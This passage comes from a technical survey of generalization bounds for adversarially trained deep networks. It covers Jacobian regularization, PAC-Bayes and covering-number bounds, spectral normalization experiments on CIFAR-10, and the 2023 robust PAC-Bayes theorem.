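This is a valid guarantee about robust performance on new images, but bounding the robust generalization gap requires subtracting R̃_n(f) from both sides, which leaves R̂_n(f) − R̃_n(f) on the right. That difference measures how loose the substitute is on the training set, and more data doesn't necessarily reduce it. If a network has a robust training error of 4% and a substitute training loss of 0.60, the bound on the gap is 56 points even when the complexity term is zero. The bound therefore can't explain why a network that fits perturbed training images does badly on perturbed test images. Xiao and colleagues add that practical adversarial training doesn't minimize R̂_n(f).

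### A substitute that people can train on directly

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, tried to remove this mismatch between theory and practice by using the same substitute for both. They approximated the loss near an image as a linear function of the pixels. Under this approximation, an ℓ∞ attack raises the cross-entropy loss by at most ε‖J‖₁,₁, where J is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel) and ‖J‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Their training objective is the ordinary loss plus λε‖J‖₁,₁, where λ is a free parameter. For ℓ2 attacks, they penalized the squared Frobenius norm of J instead.

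This substitute loss works at any depth and doesn't require PGD during training. It is only an approximate upper bound, because the linear approximation ignores curvature and a λ below 1 weakens the penalty. In the strongest ℓ∞ setting Wu and Li tried, λ was about 1/6. Because the substitute isn't guaranteed to be at least as large as the robust loss, even the inequality R̃(f) ≤ R̂(f) can fail. In the two training runs they plotted, however, the loss under PGD stayed below the substitute throughout, on both training and test images.

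Wu and Li trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked it with 20 PGD steps at ε = 0.03, a tenth of the radius that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. With the strongest penalty, the average ‖J‖₁,₁ fell from 2,289 to 76.7, robust test accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.7%, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy narrowed from 14.4 to 11.0 points. Under an ℓ2 attack, a weak penalty raised robust test accuracy by 17.5 points but widened the gap slightly, from 12.6 to 13.3 points, because the unpenalized network had also done poorly on perturbed training images. Wu and Li did not report a comparison with a network trained with PGD.

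Their complexity bound grows as the square root of the number of weights divided by n. The network has roughly 110,000 weights, and even with the smallest measured Jacobian norm, the bound on the ordinary part of the complexity exceeds 8,000. The proof also treats the limit on the Jacobian norm as fixed, although it depends on the training data. The experiments support Jacobian regularization as a method, but the bound doesn't explain the size of the gap.

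### PAC-Bayes bounds for named attacks

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, kept the loss and restricted the attacker. Their simplest case is the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step of length ε along the gradient of the loss:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖₂

The projected gradient method (PGM) repeats smaller steps, like PGD with a Euclidean ball. Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM) maximizes ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂², which penalizes longer perturbations more heavily instead of limiting them to a fixed radius.

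For FGM, the probability of error on a new attacked image is at most the fraction of attacked training images with margin at most γ, plus a term that, up to logarithms and a small term for the failure probability, has the size

((B + ε) / (γ√n)) · L√m · A · ∏‖W_i‖ · (Σ_i ‖W_i‖F² / ‖W_i‖²)^(1/2)

where

A = 1 + (ε/κ) · ∏‖W_i‖ · (‖W_1‖ + ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ + … + ‖W_1‖⋯‖W_L‖)

This is the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues with B + ε in place of B and an extra factor A, which equals 1 when ε = 0. The theorem assumes that the loss gradient has length at least κ (‖∇ℓ‖₂ ≥ κ) for every network in the class, every label and every point within ε of any possible input.

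As in the 2017 proof, Farnia and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and bound how far the outputs can move. The noise changes both the network and the attacked image. Neyshabur and colleagues had already bounded the effect of the change in the network. For the change in the image, the proof limits the change in the loss gradient, converts this into a limit on the change in the gradient's direction, and multiplies the resulting movement of the image by ∏‖W_i‖ to bound the change in the output.

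Bounding the change in the gradient requires a smooth activation function. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in the weights can switch a unit on and alter the gradient abruptly. The theorem covers smoother functions such as tanh and the ELU, which resembles a ReLU without the corner.

The constant κ enters when the gradient becomes a direction. Two gradients z₁ and z₂, at least one of which has length κ or more, give attacks that differ by at most (2ε/κ)‖z₁ − z₂‖. If a gradient has length 0.001, a change of 0.002 can reverse it, and the attacked image then jumps by 2ε. As κ approaches zero, A grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. A single flat spot in the loss near the data is enough to make κ zero, and cross-entropy gradients become very small wherever a network is confident and correct. (A PAC-Bayes proof from 2023 does without κ.)

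Even a favourable κ leaves A large. The loss in the theorem changes no faster than the outputs, so neither the gradient norm nor κ can exceed ∏‖W_i‖. For five layers with spectral norms of 1.6 and ε = 2.44, values that Farnia and colleagues used in an experiment on CIFAR-10, A is about 63 even with κ at its maximum. The same ε is 5% of the average image norm, so replacing B with B + ε adds at most about 5%. Nearly all of the increase in the bound comes from how the proof accounts for the movement of the attack.

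The PGM bound is far worse because each step can magnify the difference left by the previous one. For step size α, this magnification stays limited only if 2α/κ times the bound on how fast the gradient can change is below 1. In the five-layer example, with the 15 steps used in the experiments, the factor corresponding to A is about 10^18.

The WRM bound does not contain κ, but it requires λ to exceed the bound on how fast the gradient can change, so that the attacker's problem has a single solution. In the five-layer example, this would limit the perturbation's length to 0.04. The coefficient used on CIFAR-10 was about 0.1. With five equal layers, that would satisfy the condition only if every spectral norm were below about 0.6.

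Each of the three theorems compares errors on training and test images under one specified attack. A stronger attacker could cause more errors on new images than FGM does, so a bound on FGM errors does not bound the robust loss. Yin and colleagues therefore called this a weaker notion. But experiments also measure the gap under a particular algorithm, usually PGD, so a sharp bound for that algorithm would be directly useful.

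Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, used Rademacher complexity to bound the generalization gap of the loss under a fixed attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM is the ℓ∞ version of FGM and moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. According to Xiao and colleagues, the proof again assumes that the gradient is at least κ everywhere, and the bound has κ in its denominator. Unlike the tree and semidefinite substitutes, the FGSM loss can never be larger than the robust loss, so the bound doesn't guarantee robust performance either.

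### Computing and capping the spectral norms

The bounds of Farnia and colleagues suggest keeping the spectral norms small during adversarial training. Spectral normalization, a method already used for image-generating networks, does this. For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W, power iteration estimates the norm. It starts with a random vector u and alternates between the updates v ← Wu/‖Wu‖ and u ← Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖. The vector u converges to the direction that W stretches most, and vᵀWu converges to the spectral norm. Because the weights change little between training steps, one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's u.

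A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its full matrix W is very large. Sixty-four filters of size 5 × 5 on a 32 × 32 colour image have 4,800 weights, while W, with padding to preserve the image size, has about 200 million entries. Farnia and colleagues therefore never build W. They apply the convolution to multiply by W and the transposed convolution to multiply by Wᵀ, using operations that deep learning libraries already provide. This accounts for any stride or padding.

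An earlier method calculated only the norm of the filter weights. This can be much smaller than the convolutional layer's spectral norm, because the filter passes over each pixel several times and can amplify the same perturbation each time. When Farnia and colleagues used that method on AlexNet with a target spectral norm of 1.6, the two convolutional layers had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. With their own method, both were 1.60.

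After each estimate, the program divides W by max(1, ‖W‖/β), where β is the cap. This leaves layers already below the cap unchanged. Farnia and colleagues chose β from four to six values using 500 validation images. For AlexNet with PGM training, the whole procedure added about 5% to the running time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Normalization raised AlexNet's adversarial test accuracy by 9 points for FGM, 11 for PGM and 4 for WRM. (Rounding makes the PGM gain look like 12 in the table.) The accuracies are percentages under the attack used in training:

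| Training attack | Train, no cap | Test, no cap | Train, capped | Test, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, ℓ2 | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| PGM, ℓ2 | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| WRM | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |
| FGM, ℓ∞ | 100 | 51 | 67 | 56 |
| PGM, ℓ∞ | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |

The gap narrowed in every row, though partly because the capped networks fitted the training set less closely. With WRM it fell by 28 points, of which 24 came from lower training accuracy. The evidence is cleaner for two larger networks, which both fitted the training set perfectly. Under ℓ2 PGM, capping raised the test accuracy of an Inception network from 53% to 58% and that of a ResNet from 49% to 55%, leaving gaps of 42 and 45 points.

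Across six architectures on CIFAR-10, capping raised test accuracy in 19 of 20 combinations of network and attack. The exception was an ELU version of AlexNet trained with WRM, whose accuracy didn't change. The same network gained 8 points under each of the other two attacks, much like the ReLU version, so the smoothness assumption seems to matter more for the proof than for the method. Under ordinary training, both versions of AlexNet had 79% test accuracy with or without capping, which suggests that large norms do more harm under attack.

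Farnia and colleagues also compared spectral normalization with other regularizers on AlexNet under PGM. Validation accuracy was 48% without regularization, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalization. The comparison favours spectral normalization, since they tuned β but reported only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. A better control is the earlier normalization method, which reached 55% with the same nominal cap but much larger convolutional norms. However, the two methods also differed in training accuracy, which was 100% with the earlier method and 92% with the correct cap.

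These experiments change the norms directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between norms and generalization gaps. They give less support to the formula in the bound. Farnia and colleagues found that capping the norms tightened their FGM and PGM bounds by a factor of about 100,000, while the measured gap for ℓ2 PGM fell only from 49 to 30 points. They checked the κ assumption with a histogram of gradient lengths at the training images of a capped AlexNet, but the theorem needs the limit to hold at every nearby point, for every label and every network in the class.

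Every reported accuracy was also measured against FGM, PGM or WRM attacks. Farnia and colleagues left other attacks, including DeepFool and the optimization-based attacks of Carlini and Wagner, to future work. A stronger attack could lower the accuracy of the capped and uncapped networks by different amounts, so the gain in true robust accuracy could be smaller or larger than the 9, 11 and 4 points measured.

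## Covering the true robust loss, 2020 to 2022

The simplest network beyond a linear classifier has one hidden layer of ReLU units. In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues bounded the adversarial Rademacher complexity of such networks without using a substitute loss. Their proof relies on the form that the best attack takes when there is only one hidden layer. With m hidden units, and up to logarithms, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, restate the bound as

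B̃ · ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ · (1 + √(d(m + 1))) / √n

Here B̃ is the largest Euclidean norm a perturbed input can have, which is at most B + max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · ε. For the CIFAR-sized images used earlier, B̃ is 29.7 under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, compared with B = 28.

The last factor enlarges the bound the most. It is about 558 for a network with 3,072 inputs and 100 hidden units, whereas the bound for a linear classifier with bounded Euclidean norm has no such factor. The number under the root is close to the number of weights in the network, so the bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. Awasthi and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on the width, but it requires further conditions on the weights and contains quantities that depend on the training sample. Neither proof extends to deeper networks, for which nobody has a usable description of the best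 attack.

### The intermediate adversarial example

In a 2022 preprint, published in a journal in June 2026, Xiao and colleagues showed that a covering argument doesn't need such a description. The argument only requires comparing the robust losses of two networks, and a single perturbed input is enough for that.

Fix an example (x, y). Let h₁(x′) and h₂(x′) be the losses of two networks on a perturbed input x′, and let h̃₁ and h̃₂ be their robust losses, the maxima over all allowed x′. The lemma states that some allowed input x̄ satisfies

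|h̃₁ − h̃₂| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|

Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. The lemma requires continuous losses and a closed, bounded set of allowed inputs, so that each maximum exists.

For the proof, let x₁ be a worst-case input for the first network and x₂ one for the second, so that h̃₁ = h₁(x₁) and h̃₂ = h₂(x₂). Suppose that h₁(x₁) ≥ h₂(x₂), and choose x̄ = x₁. No allowed input gives the second network a higher loss than x₂ does, so h₂(x₁) ≤ h₂(x₂), and therefore

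0 ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₁)

In the other case, h₁(x₁) < h₂(x₂), choose x̄ = x₂. Now h₁(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁), and

0 < h₂(x₂) − h₁(x₁) ≤ h₂(x₂) − h₁(x₂)

Each line gives the lemma for its case. The intermediate adversarial example is the worst-case input for whichever network has the larger robust loss.

For example, let the clean input be 1 and ε = 0.5, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and let the losses be h₁(x) = 1 + 0.2x and h₂(x) = 1 − 0.1x. The maximum of h₁ is 1.3, at x = 1.5, and the maximum of h₂ is 0.95, at x = 0.5, so the robust losses differ by 0.35. The robust loss of h₁ is larger, so x̄ = 1.5, where the two losses are 1.3 and 0.85 and differ by 0.45. Neither the clean input nor 0.5 would have worked, because the losses at those points differ by only 0.3 and 0.15.

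The slopes 0.2 and −0.1 differ by 0.3, and no allowed input is larger than 1.5, so their losses differ by at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 wherever x̄ is. A cover needs only this bound. Suppose the slope can be anything between −1 and 1, and we want a finite set of slopes such that every loss is within 0.1 of the loss for one of them. At the clean input, 10 evenly spaced slopes are enough. The robust loss needs 15, because the slopes must be closer together by a factor of 1.5.

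### From robust losses to weight matrices

Suppose that each layer i of a deep network has a matrix W_i with ‖W_i‖F at most a_i. For each layer, there is a finite set of matrices such that every permitted W_i is within δ_i of one of them. Replacing each matrix in a network f with the nearest one from its layer's set gives a network f′. By the lemma, there is an intermediate adversarial example x̄ for each training image. If the loss changes no faster than the outputs, the robust losses of f and f′ on that image differ by at most ‖f(x̄) − f′(x̄)‖.

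To bound this difference, exchange the matrices one layer at a time. The layers before layer i stretch x̄ to a length of at most B̃ · a_1⋯a_{i−1}. Exchanging W_i moves the layer's output by at most δ_i times that length, and the later layers magnify the movement by at most a_{i+1}⋯a_L. Adding up the exchanges gives

‖f(x̄) − f′(x̄)‖ ≤ B̃ · ∏a_k · Σ_i δ_i / a_i

The right-hand side depends on x̄ only through its largest possible length, so it doesn't matter that x̄ depends on every layer of both networks, which was the obstacle to the earlier layer-by-layer proofs. The finite sets of matrices yield a cover of the robust losses, and the logarithm of the cover's size is the sum of the logarithms of the sets' sizes over all layers.

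A ball of radius a in a space of k dimensions can be covered by (3a/δ)^k balls of radius δ. For a weight matrix, k is the number of entries. With P weights in the whole network, the logarithm of the covering number is therefore P times a logarithm, and Dudley's integral turns this into a factor of √P. For two classes, Xiao and colleagues obtain

ARC ≤ (24/√n) · max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (B + ε) · √(P log(3L)) · ∏a_i

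In this formula B limits the ℓp norm of the inputs, the norm that the attacker uses. For p ≤ 2 the dimension factor is 1, and with layers of width m the bound is of order

(B + ε) · m · √(L log L) · ∏‖W_i‖F / √n

For one hidden layer, this has the same form as the 2020 bound but saves a factor of √(log n), about 3.3 for CIFAR-10. (Xiao and colleagues assume that the class contains a network with zero robust loss on every example. The proof can do without this, because subtracting the constant loss of the all-zero network from every function leaves the complexity unchanged.)

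For p > 2, the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) multiplies B as well as ε, so it enlarges the bound even when ε is 0. Under an ℓ∞ attack on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, B is 1 and the factor is √3,072, or about 55. The factor times B + ε is then 57, compared with 55 without an attack, so the attack adds little. Most of the product comes from measuring clean images by their largest pixel value, because an image with no pixel value above 1 can still have a Euclidean norm of 55. The proof uses only the Euclidean norm of x̄, so B̃ can replace the whole product, which gives 29.7 for typical images.

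With more than two classes, the ramp loss of the margin changes at most 2/γ times as fast as the vector of scores, so the constant 24 becomes 48/γ and the theorem becomes a margin bound. The probability that some allowed perturbation causes an error on a new image is at most the fraction of training images with robust margin at most γ, plus 2 · ARC and the usual term for the failure probability. The number of classes affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last weight matrix.

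### What covering the weights costs

The journal theorem uses Frobenius norms, but Xiao and colleagues restated it in the 2024 paper with operator norms, which here are spectral norms. This change makes the bound much smaller. The same proof works with spectral norms throughout, because the exchange argument depends only on how far a matrix can stretch a vector, and the count (3a/δ)^k holds for balls in any norm.

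The earlier example of five layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights shows the difference. It uses n = 50,000 and B · ∏‖W_i‖ / γ = 1 with spectral norms. The values leave out constants and logarithms. They also leave out ε, which would change them only slightly.

| Bound | Orthogonal matrices | Rank-one matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 covering bound, ordinary loss | 50 | 1.6 |
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 300,000,000 | 10 |
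| Weight cover, spectral norms | 10 | 10 |

An orthogonal matrix of this size has a Frobenius norm about 32 times its spectral norm, and the bound multiplies five such factors together. With spectral norms, the weight cover gives 10 in both columns because √(P/n) is 10. For orthogonal matrices, this is even better than the 2017 bound for the ordinary loss, since that bound grows like L^(3/2) instead of √L. For rank-one matrices, it is about six times worse than the 2017 bound.

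The factor of width is thus the price of ignoring structure in the weights. Bartlett and colleagues covered the outputs of each layer on known inputs, and many different weight matrices give nearly the same outputs on those inputs. Under attack, the input to a layer could point in any direction, so a cover of the weights has to distinguish matrices that behave alike on the actual data. If every matrix is known in advance to have rank at most r, the factor m falls to √(rm), as Xiao and colleagues point out. The 2017 bound needs no such restriction, because it takes the structure from the norms of the trained weights. (In 2024, Xiao and colleagues removed the width factor for the robust loss too.)

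### A lower bound

Xiao and colleagues also proved that for some activation function and some training set, the complexity of the robust margins is at least a constant times

(B + ε) · ∏a_i / √n

The proof relies on linear functions in the class, as does the lower bound of Yin and colleagues for spectral norms. When the activation function is the identity, it is enough to consider networks whose first matrix has a single nonzero row w and whose later matrices each have a single nonzero entry a_i.

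Nearly the same construction works with ReLU in place of the identity activation when ε ≤ B. Every training input is (B, 0, …, 0) with label +1, the network depends only on the first coordinate, and its last weight is either a_L or −a_L. The robust margins of these two networks are (B − ε)∏a_i and −(B + ε)∏a_i. Let v be the sum of the random signs. If v is positive, the first network gives the larger correlation with the signs, v(B − ε)∏a_i. If v is negative, the second does, with |v|(B + ε)∏a_i. The two cases are equally likely, so ε cancels on average, leaving B · ∏a_i times the mean of |v|, which is at least √(n/2). The complexity is therefore at least B · ∏a_i / √(2n), which is at least (B + ε) · ∏a_i / (2√(2n)) because ε ≤ B.

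The upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the input norm, the radius, the product of norms and n. They differ by a factor of m√(L log L), which is about 2,800 for five layers of width 1,000. Like the lower bound for linear classifiers, this lower bound applies to robust margins and not necessarily to robust losses.

### Covering the perturbations

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bounded the same robust loss by a different method. They treat the loss on each training image as a function of the perturbation δ. If the losses of two networks differ by at most ζ for every allowed δ, then their maxima over δ also differ by at most ζ. This elementary fact is essentially the lemma of Xiao and colleagues. Both groups present their result as the first for deep networks, and Xiao and colleagues say their own preprint came slightly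 earlier.

That still leaves infinitely many perturbations to compare. Suppose the loss changes at most λ times as fast as δ. Mustafa and colleagues choose a finite grid with a point within ζ/(2λ) of every allowed perturbation, so the values on the grid determine the loss everywhere to within ζ/2. They add every grid perturbation to every training image, producing an enlarged sample that doesn't depend on the network. An existing covering theorem for ordinary losses then applies to this sample with accuracy ζ/2.

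Even with only three values per pixel, −ε, 0 and ε, the enlarged sample contains 3^3,072 points, or about 10^1,466, for each CIFAR-sized image. Nobody has to construct it, and the generalization bound grows only like the square root of the logarithm of its size. For this grid, that square root is about 58. The covering theorem must control the largest error over the sample, because an average over so many points would hide a single damaging perturbation.

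For an ℓ∞ attack on a deep network, the resulting bound on the robust gap has the size, leaving out a constant and some small terms,

(L(B + ε√d) / (γ√n)) · ∏‖W_i‖ · (Σ_i ‖W_i‖₂,₁² / ‖W_i‖²)^(1/2) · Q

where B is again a Euclidean norm and Q is about log n · √(d · log(6ελn/γ)). (The last layer uses slightly different norms.) When all layers have the same ratio of norms, everything before Q equals the 2017 covering bound with B + ε√d in place of B. The method therefore preserves the advantage of structured weights but adds the factor Q.

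In the 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues calculated that Q is at least of order √(Ld). The original formula supports this if the layers' spectral norms are large enough. The √d comes from the number of dimensions of the grid, and the √L comes from λ, which contains the product of the spectral norms of all layers after the first. The logarithm of that product grows in proportion to L only if the norms typically exceed 1 by some fixed factor. If they all equal 1, Q still contains √d but not √L.

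For networks of moderate depth, √L has little effect. One example is a five-layer network of width 1,000 with spectral norms of 1.6, γ = 1, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, in which the absolute weights into each first-layer unit sum to at most 1. The logarithm that multiplies d is then about 15, of which the spectral norms contribute about 2 and the sample size about 11. In the example with 1,000 inputs, even a factor of √d alone would raise the table's values of 50 and 1.6 to about 1,600 and 50.

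Mustafa and colleagues note that the dimension enters their bound twice. They attribute the √d in B + ε√d to the same mismatch of norms as in the linear case, and this factor disappears for ℓ2 attacks. The √d in Q reflects the complexity of the set of perturbations, and it remains for ℓ2 attacks because an ℓ2 ball also has d dimensions. This second factor would fall to √d′ if the perturbations lay on a surface of lower dimension d′, so Mustafa and colleagues suggest projecting inputs onto such a surface.

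Linear classifiers provide good evidence that the √d in Q is an artifact of the proof. The method gives a bound of order d for them, while the earlier bounds are of order √d and have matching lower bounds. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that the exact formula for the linear attack makes a grid unnecessary. They expect that a closer analysis of how the perturbations interact with the network could reduce the factor in deep networks too.

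### Other attacks and faster rates

The grid method also covers attacks that don't add a small perturbation to each pixel, as long as the attack has parameters and the loss changes at a limited rate as they vary. Mustafa and colleagues apply it to rotations and shears. Even a small rotation can change some pixels from black to white, so an ℓ∞ ball that contained it would have to allow almost any image. But a 2 × 2 matrix describes the whole transformation, so the grid has four dimensions instead of 3,072, and the input dimension appears only inside logarithms. They present the resulting generalization bound as the first for an attack outside the ℓp family.

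The weight cover could also handle such attacks, although the journal theorem is limited to ℓp balls. The intermediate adversarial example exists for any closed, bounded set of allowed inputs, and the rest of the proof requires only a limit on the Euclidean length of those inputs. The proof also doesn't require the loss to change at a limited rate with the attack's parameters. The grid method still has one advantage for problems with many classes, because its bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes if the norms stay fixed.

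Mustafa and colleagues also proved a bound that improves when the robust training loss is small. For a smoothed ramp loss, the bound falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, when the robust training loss is zero. This condition is plausible because adversarially trained networks often come close to fitting their training set. But the faster bound also squares the complexity, so it helps only when the usual bound is already below about 1. If the usual bound is 50, for example, squaring it gives 2,500.

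### Unfolding networks

Kouni's *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to networks that reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements, as in some forms of medical imaging. An unfolding network turns each step of an iterative optimization algorithm into a layer. In the design Kouni studied, all L layers share one learned N-row matrix, which transforms the signal into one with few nonzero entries. The bound on the generalization gap under attack scales roughly like √(NL log(1 + ε)).

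This result covers the one-step gradient attack with an ℓ2 radius, not the true worst case, and the theorem again assumes that the gradient never falls below a fixed positive length. It is therefore closer to the earlier bounds for named attacks. Kouni also found in experiments that networks with larger N withstood stronger attacks better, although the bound on the gap between training and test error grows with N. The two are compatible, because a network can have a lower error under attack and still have a larger gap.

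Kouni's bound contains no product of norms outside a logarithm. The proof bounds how fast the attacked output can change with the shared matrix, and assumes the outputs are bounded. Covering the set of possible matrices then makes the bound depend on that rate only through a logarithm, which turns a product over L layers into a sum.

The same step is available for classifiers, because the ramp loss always lies between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues continue Dudley's integral up to a limit proportional to B̃ · ∏a_i / γ. Stopping it at 1 instead, and using spectral norms, gives a bound of order

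√(P · log(L · B̃ · ∏‖W_i‖ / γ) / n)

whenever the ratio B̃ · ∏‖W_i‖ / γ is large. If the ratio is 10⁹ in the five-layer example, this comes to about 47 before constants, instead of 10¹⁰. It is still far too large to guarantee anything, and for a given n it depends almost entirely on the number of weights. The attack radius appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound is nearly the same for ordinary and robust losses.

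## The PAC-Bayes route, 2023: perturbing weights under attack

The covering proofs of 2022 applied to the true robust loss, but one added a factor that grows with the input dimension and the other did not use structure in the weights. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) avoids both problems by adapting the 2017 PAC-Bayes proof. Its bound for the robust loss has the same form as the bound for the ordinary loss, with B + ε in place of B.

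### What the noise has to do

Let w be the trained weights, u the random noise that a PAC-Bayes proof adds to them, and P the distribution over weights chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the noisy networks on new examples exceeds their average training error by at most

2 √(2(KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1))

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of w + u is from P. More noise makes the two distributions overlap more, which lowers the divergence.

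Neyshabur and colleagues extended the bound from the noisy networks to the trained one by requiring that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes the margin on every possible input by less than γ/2. The proof discards any noise that changes a margin by γ/2 or more. If the trained network gets a new image wrong, each remaining noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on it. If a remaining noisy copy has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training image, the trained network has a margin below γ on it. The trained network's error on new images is therefore at most the fraction of training images on which its margin is at most γ, plus the divergence term. Discarding up to half of the noise raises the divergence to at most 2(KL + 1), so that term is 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

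The noise must therefore be small enough to preserve the margins and as large as possible otherwise.

### Why an attack seemed to rule this out

The 2017 proof limits how much any margin can change by limiting how much each score can change. If no score moves by more than γ/4, no margin moves by more than γ/2. Farnia and colleagues kept this condition for attacked images, so they had to compare the trained network's scores on its own attacked image with the noisy copy's scores on a different attacked image.

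Those scores can jump even when the noise is tiny. Suppose an attacker can turn a cat image into version A or version B. The trained network scores A at 3.00 for cat and 2.50 for dog, and B at 1.00 for cat and 0.49 for dog. The attacker chooses A because its margin is 0.50, while B's is 0.51. If the noise lowers only B's cat score, by 0.02, B's margin falls to 0.49. The attacker then switches to B, and the attacked cat score drops from 3.00 to 0.98.

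The product of spectral norms limits such a jump, because under an ℓ2 attack A and B are at most 2ε apart and their scores differ by at most 2ε∏‖W_i‖. But this limit doesn't shrink with the noise, so if it exceeds the required γ/4, reducing the noise won't help bring it down. Farnia and colleagues avoided the jump with their lower limit κ on the length of the loss gradient.

### The robust margin is stable

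In the same example, the robust margin falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced the vector of scores with the robust margin, which is a single number.

Let M(x′) be the margin of the trained network on a perturbed image x′, let M′(x′) be the margin of its noisy copy, and let M̃ and M̃′ be the smallest values of each over the allowed perturbations. Some allowed image x̄ satisfies

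|M̃ − M̃′| ≤ |M(x̄) − M′(x̄)|

The image x̄ is the worst case for whichever network has the smaller robust margin. The argument is the same as the one behind the intermediate adversarial example, with minimum margins in place of maximum losses. In the example, x̄ is B, where the two networks' margins are 0.51 and 0.49. This difference of 0.02 is larger than the 0.01 change in the robust margin.

Both networks now receive the same image, so the perturbation bound of 2017 applies. Let U_i be the noise added to W_i, with ‖U_i‖ at most ‖W_i‖/L. Each layer stretches the error that it receives by at most ‖W_i‖ + ‖U_i‖, which is at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_i‖, and adds an error of its own of at most ‖U_i‖ times the length of the incoming signal. Over L layers the factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to at most e, about 2.72. A margin is the difference between two scores, which adds a factor of 2, and x̄ has length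 at most B + ε. The robust margin therefore changes by at most

2e(B + ε) · ∏‖W_k‖ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖ / ‖W_i‖

The same formula holds for the ordinary margin with B in place of B + ε, because the attack affects the formula only by increasing the maximum input norm.

### Choosing the noise level

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing another by the same constant doesn't change its outputs. The proof can therefore give every layer the same spectral norm β, where β^L = ∏‖W_i‖. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. With probability at least 1/2, all L noise matrices have a spectral norm of at most σ√(2m ln(4Lm)). Substituting this into the formula above and requiring a change of at most γ/2 gives

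σ = γ / (42 · L(B + ε) · β^(L−1) · √(m ln(4Lm)))

The distribution P is a Gaussian with the same σ, centred at zero. P must not depend on the training data, but σ depends on β, which does. The proof therefore fixes a grid of possible values for β in advance, proves the bound for each, and uses the value closest to the trained network's β. For five layers and 50,000 examples, about 15 values are enough. The grid adds a small logarithmic term to the bound, and the mismatch between β and its grid value accounts for a factor of e in the constant 42.

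The divergence between two Gaussians with the same σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². One centre is zero and the other is w, so

KL = Σ_i ‖W_i‖F² / (2σ²)

The Frobenius norms thus enter the bound as the distance of the trained weights from zero. The other factors come from the noise scale σ. The errors of the L layers add up, so the noise in each must be L times smaller, which multiplies the divergence by L². The factor m ln(4Lm) comes from the spectral norm of a random matrix.

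### The theorem and its predecessors

For an ℓ2 attack, Xiao and colleagues proved the following for all weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability that some allowed perturbation causes an error on a new example is at most the fraction of training examples with robust margin at most γ, plus a constant times

√( [(B + ε)² · L² · m ln(Lm) · ∏‖W_i‖² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖F² / ‖W_i‖²) + ln(Ln/δ)] / (γ²n) )

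For other ℓp attacks, B + ε is multiplied by max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)), as in the weight cover, and B̃ can again replace the whole product. For CIFAR-sized images under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, the bound is about 6% larger than the ordinary bound for the same norms and margin.

| | Ordinary loss, 2017 | One-step attack, 2018 | Worst case, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | B | B + ε | B + ε |
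| Depth and width | L√(m ln(Lm)) | L√(m ln(Lm)) | L√(m ln(Lm)) |
| Extra factor | none | A, which contains ε/κ | none |
| Activation | ReLU | smooth | ReLU |
| Condition on gradients | none | length at least κ | none |
| Condition on layers | none | similar spectral norms | none |

In the earlier five-layer example with spectral norms of 1.6, removing A makes the bound at least 63 times smaller, and the new bound also covers every attack within the radius. (When Xiao and colleagues restate the 2018 bound, they leave out a square on this factor, so their comparison understates the improvement.)

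Whether the 2023 bound improves on the covering bounds depends on the weights. For five layers with 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices, under the assumptions used earlier, it comes to about 53 for orthogonal matrices and 1.7 for rank-one matrices, before constants and logarithms. The weight cover with spectral norms gave 10 in both cases, which is lower than the 2023 bound for orthogonal matrices and higher for rank-one matrices. Including the constants and logarithms from the 2023 proof raises the rank-one figure from 1.7 to more than 600.

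### Other attacks and residual networks

As in the weight cover, the shape of the perturbation set affects the bound only through the length of x̄. If the attacker can replace x with any image in some set C(x), then B + ε becomes D, the greatest Euclidean length of any image the attacker can produce. Rotating an image barely changes its length, so the bound for rotations is nearly the same as the ordinary one and needs no grid of perturbations.

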